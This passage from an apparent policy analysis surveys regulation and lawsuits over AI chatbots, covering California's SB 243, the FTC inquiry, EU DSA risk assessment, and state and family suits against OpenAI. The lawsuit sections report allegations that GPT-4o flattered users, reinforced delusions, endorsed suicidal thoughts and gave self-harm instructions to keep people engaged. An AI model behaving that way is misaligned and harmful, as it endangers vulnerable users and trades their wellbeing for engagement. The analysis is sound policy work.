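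States may also have to defend their authority against the federal government. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* discusses the letter alongside President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The order makes an exception for child safety, but that exception might not cover a state rule about how companies approve chatbots for adults.

### Companion chatbots in California and at the FTC

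California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The word "only" makes it hard for OpenAI to claim the exemption for ChatGPT, even though many people use it for work.

An operator may not let such a chatbot talk with users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Instagram's reminders were optional for years, and very few teenagers turned them on.

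A company must have the protocol to stay on the market, and it cannot use higher usage to justify going without one. But SB 243 does not require the company to compare a new version of its chatbot with the old one, test for sycophancy or record why it overruled a tester, so GPT-4o could have met the law's conditions and still flattered people.

Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in distress or when the chatbot gets better at noticing distress. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

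Earlier versions of the bill went further. The summary in BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) includes a ban on unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement, but the enacted law does not. The ban would have applied to a design that raises usage, whether or not the chatbot ever mentioned suicide. A bill to amend the enacted law, SB 300, passed an Assembly committee by 12 votes to 1 on July 1, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*.

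The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how AI chatbots affect children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The FTC used its power to study an industry, so the companies must answer but need not change anything. Their answers could show whether each company has a measure of harm to compare with its usage figures.

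### Risk assessment in the European Union

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

Under Article 34, a company must assess the risks from the design of its service and its algorithms, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being. It must do so every year and before it deploys any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Under Article 35, it must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing its ranking system. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

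These duties might have changed how Facebook handled its 2020 dispute over downstream MSI, in which Zuckerberg ruled out a wider fix if it came with a "material tradeoff". Under the DSA, Facebook would have had to include the spread of false and inflammatory posts in its assessment, keep the supporting documents for at least three years and explain to the Commission why its narrower fix was enough. It could have argued that a wider fix was disproportionate, but it would have had to support that argument with figures, and calling the tradeoff "material" would probably not have been enough.

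The DSA also requires a compliance department that is independent of the company's operations and reports directly to top management. Compliance officers must make sure the company identifies its risks and takes measures against them. This is the closest binding law comes to what the attorneys general requested, though the officers can't veto a launch.

The biggest gap comes from the phrase "critical impact". Companies make thousands of small changes, and each company is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to need an assessment. OpenAI described HH as an update with subtle changes. A company that honestly believed its changes were subtle would have seen no need for a special assessment before launch, and the annual one might have come months later.

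In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night, numbers that a growth team might report as a success.

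The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and suggested changes to the app's basic design, such as phasing out infinite scroll. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and the company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that might restrict addictive design on services too small to be covered by Articles 34 and 35. The Commission consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve any proposal, so it could not affect launches for some time.

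### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together suits from several counties. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

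The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their lawyers also argue that GPT-4o prioritized engagement and long conversations over safety. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the families, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people", according to To Vima.

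OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress. In court it has denied causing the deaths. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, OpenAI answered in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, the safeguards were operating, but the parents could still argue that ChatGPT was badly designed because it kept the conversation going after so many warnings.

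A company's reason for a launch can affect how much it owes in damages. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, but a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. Plaintiffs therefore have a financial reason to find out which executives knew about staff warnings. HH was live for only a few days, so plaintiffs may gain more from showing why OpenAI restored GG and kept GPT-4o as the default until August 2025.

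The coordination order determines where the cases are heard. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described OpenAI's liability as an open question. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal suit over a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself. No internal document about the April 2025 launch appears to have become public through any of these suits.

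### What the states allege

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) against the company and Sam Altman on June 1. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and commercial gain before safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

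PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. Six months earlier, Uthmeier had signed the attorneys general's letter, which described sycophancy from thumbs ratings as unintended. The published evidence fits the letter better. Florida would have a stronger case if it argued that OpenAI kept a sycophantic model after learning how the model behaved, because it would not need to show that anyone planned the flattery.

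Eight more states filed suits with similar claims on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The states present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to increase engagement and make users dependent. They also say that whistleblowers had alerted OpenAI to dangers it failed to reduce.

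*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, explains that the states' lawsuits are mainly consumer protection cases. The states must persuade courts that OpenAI misled the public about safety, so a warning that managers overruled is useful evidence of what the company knew. But a company can avoid charges of deception by promising less. OpenAI would have been more honest if it had announced HH as a model that might flatter people, though the users at risk would still have had the same chatbot.

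The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, after many of the incidents in the complaints.

### Publishing tests and protecting staff

The attorneys general asked companies to release safety test results before each launch, and to let academics and civil society groups test models beforehand and publish their findings without the company's approval. Outside testers might have caught HH's flattery. Publishing OpenAI's own results would have helped less, because none of its tests measured sycophancy.

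To expose lock-in, a company would also have to publish its A/B test results, including how many users took part, how far each metric moved and what staff had flagged. The EU has gone furthest toward this. Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from designated platforms to study risks in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of such data. But researchers must describe the data they want, which is difficult if the company has never disclosed the test.

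Employees know which tests took place. The attorneys general asked for reporting channels and protections for staff and contractors who raise concerns about sycophancy, but the details they listed mostly concern user complaints. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A tester would have trouble meeting that standard by saying only that HH "felt off", but would have a much better claim if they reported that the chatbot had praised somebody for stopping their medication.

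### Free speech, trade secrets and definitions

OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression, but it did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behavior. A ranking system built to raise engagement nearly fits that description. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

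The free speech objection is strongest against a rule about what a chatbot may say. If a state banned excessive agreement, officials would have to decide which opinions deserved agreement. Requiring a company to test for sycophancy and record its decision would interfere less with speech, but companies could still challenge the requirement. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech.

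Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit some disclosures. The attorneys general asked companies to publish the specific changes they make to training data and methods after finding sycophantic outputs. Publishing those changes would help competitors, and publishing the exact test prompts would make it easier to train a model to pass the tests. But a rival learns little from reading that a less flattering version lost 0.5% of its daily users. Under the DSA, a platform that objects to a researcher's data request on confidentiality grounds must propose another way to provide the data.

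The harm is also hard to define. The attorneys general call an output "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, including anything that makes the chatbot seem human. By that definition, a wrong date for a battle qualifies. The attorneys general asked companies to notify users promptly of potentially harmful delusional outputs, but a company that applied the definition literally would send so many notices that people would ignore them.

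Heavy use is also hard to classify, since someone who opens a chatbot every day may be practicing Spanish or developing a delusion. The Commission avoided part of this problem with TikTok by looking at specific signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night. A regulator could likewise require a company to investigate when such a sign increases, without assuming that every additional hour is harmful.

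### Whether liability discourages research

Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own researchers. The lawyers would have had less to quote if Instagram had never interviewed teenagers about unwanted contact or estimated how much of it private accounts would prevent. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do this kind of research.

In an invented example, a feature has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. If the company runs a study and finds the harm, plaintiffs who obtain the study will have an 80% chance of winning $200 million, so the company would rather spend $60 million on a fix. The expected cost of running the study is therefore 30% of $60 million, or $18 million. If the company doesn't run one, plaintiffs have only a 10% chance of proving any harm that exists, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $6 million, which is $12 million less than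 with the study.

Some evidence suggests that companies reason this way. In September 2025, Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers had restricted research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. In October 2025, however, OpenAI published its estimates of psychosis and emotional attachment among users while families were already suing it.

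Lawmakers could bar such studies as evidence in court, but in the example the company could then run the study, ignore the result and still face an expected cost of only $6 million. A fine of more than $12 million for failing to run the study would work better. The company would run it, and if it found harm, the risk of losing in court would push it to pay for the fix.

Article 34 of the DSA is a requirement of this kind. A company can still satisfy such a requirement easily by running a study too small to detect a rise in harm and truthfully reporting no significant change. To prevent this, regulators would have to specify the smallest rise that a study must be able to detect.
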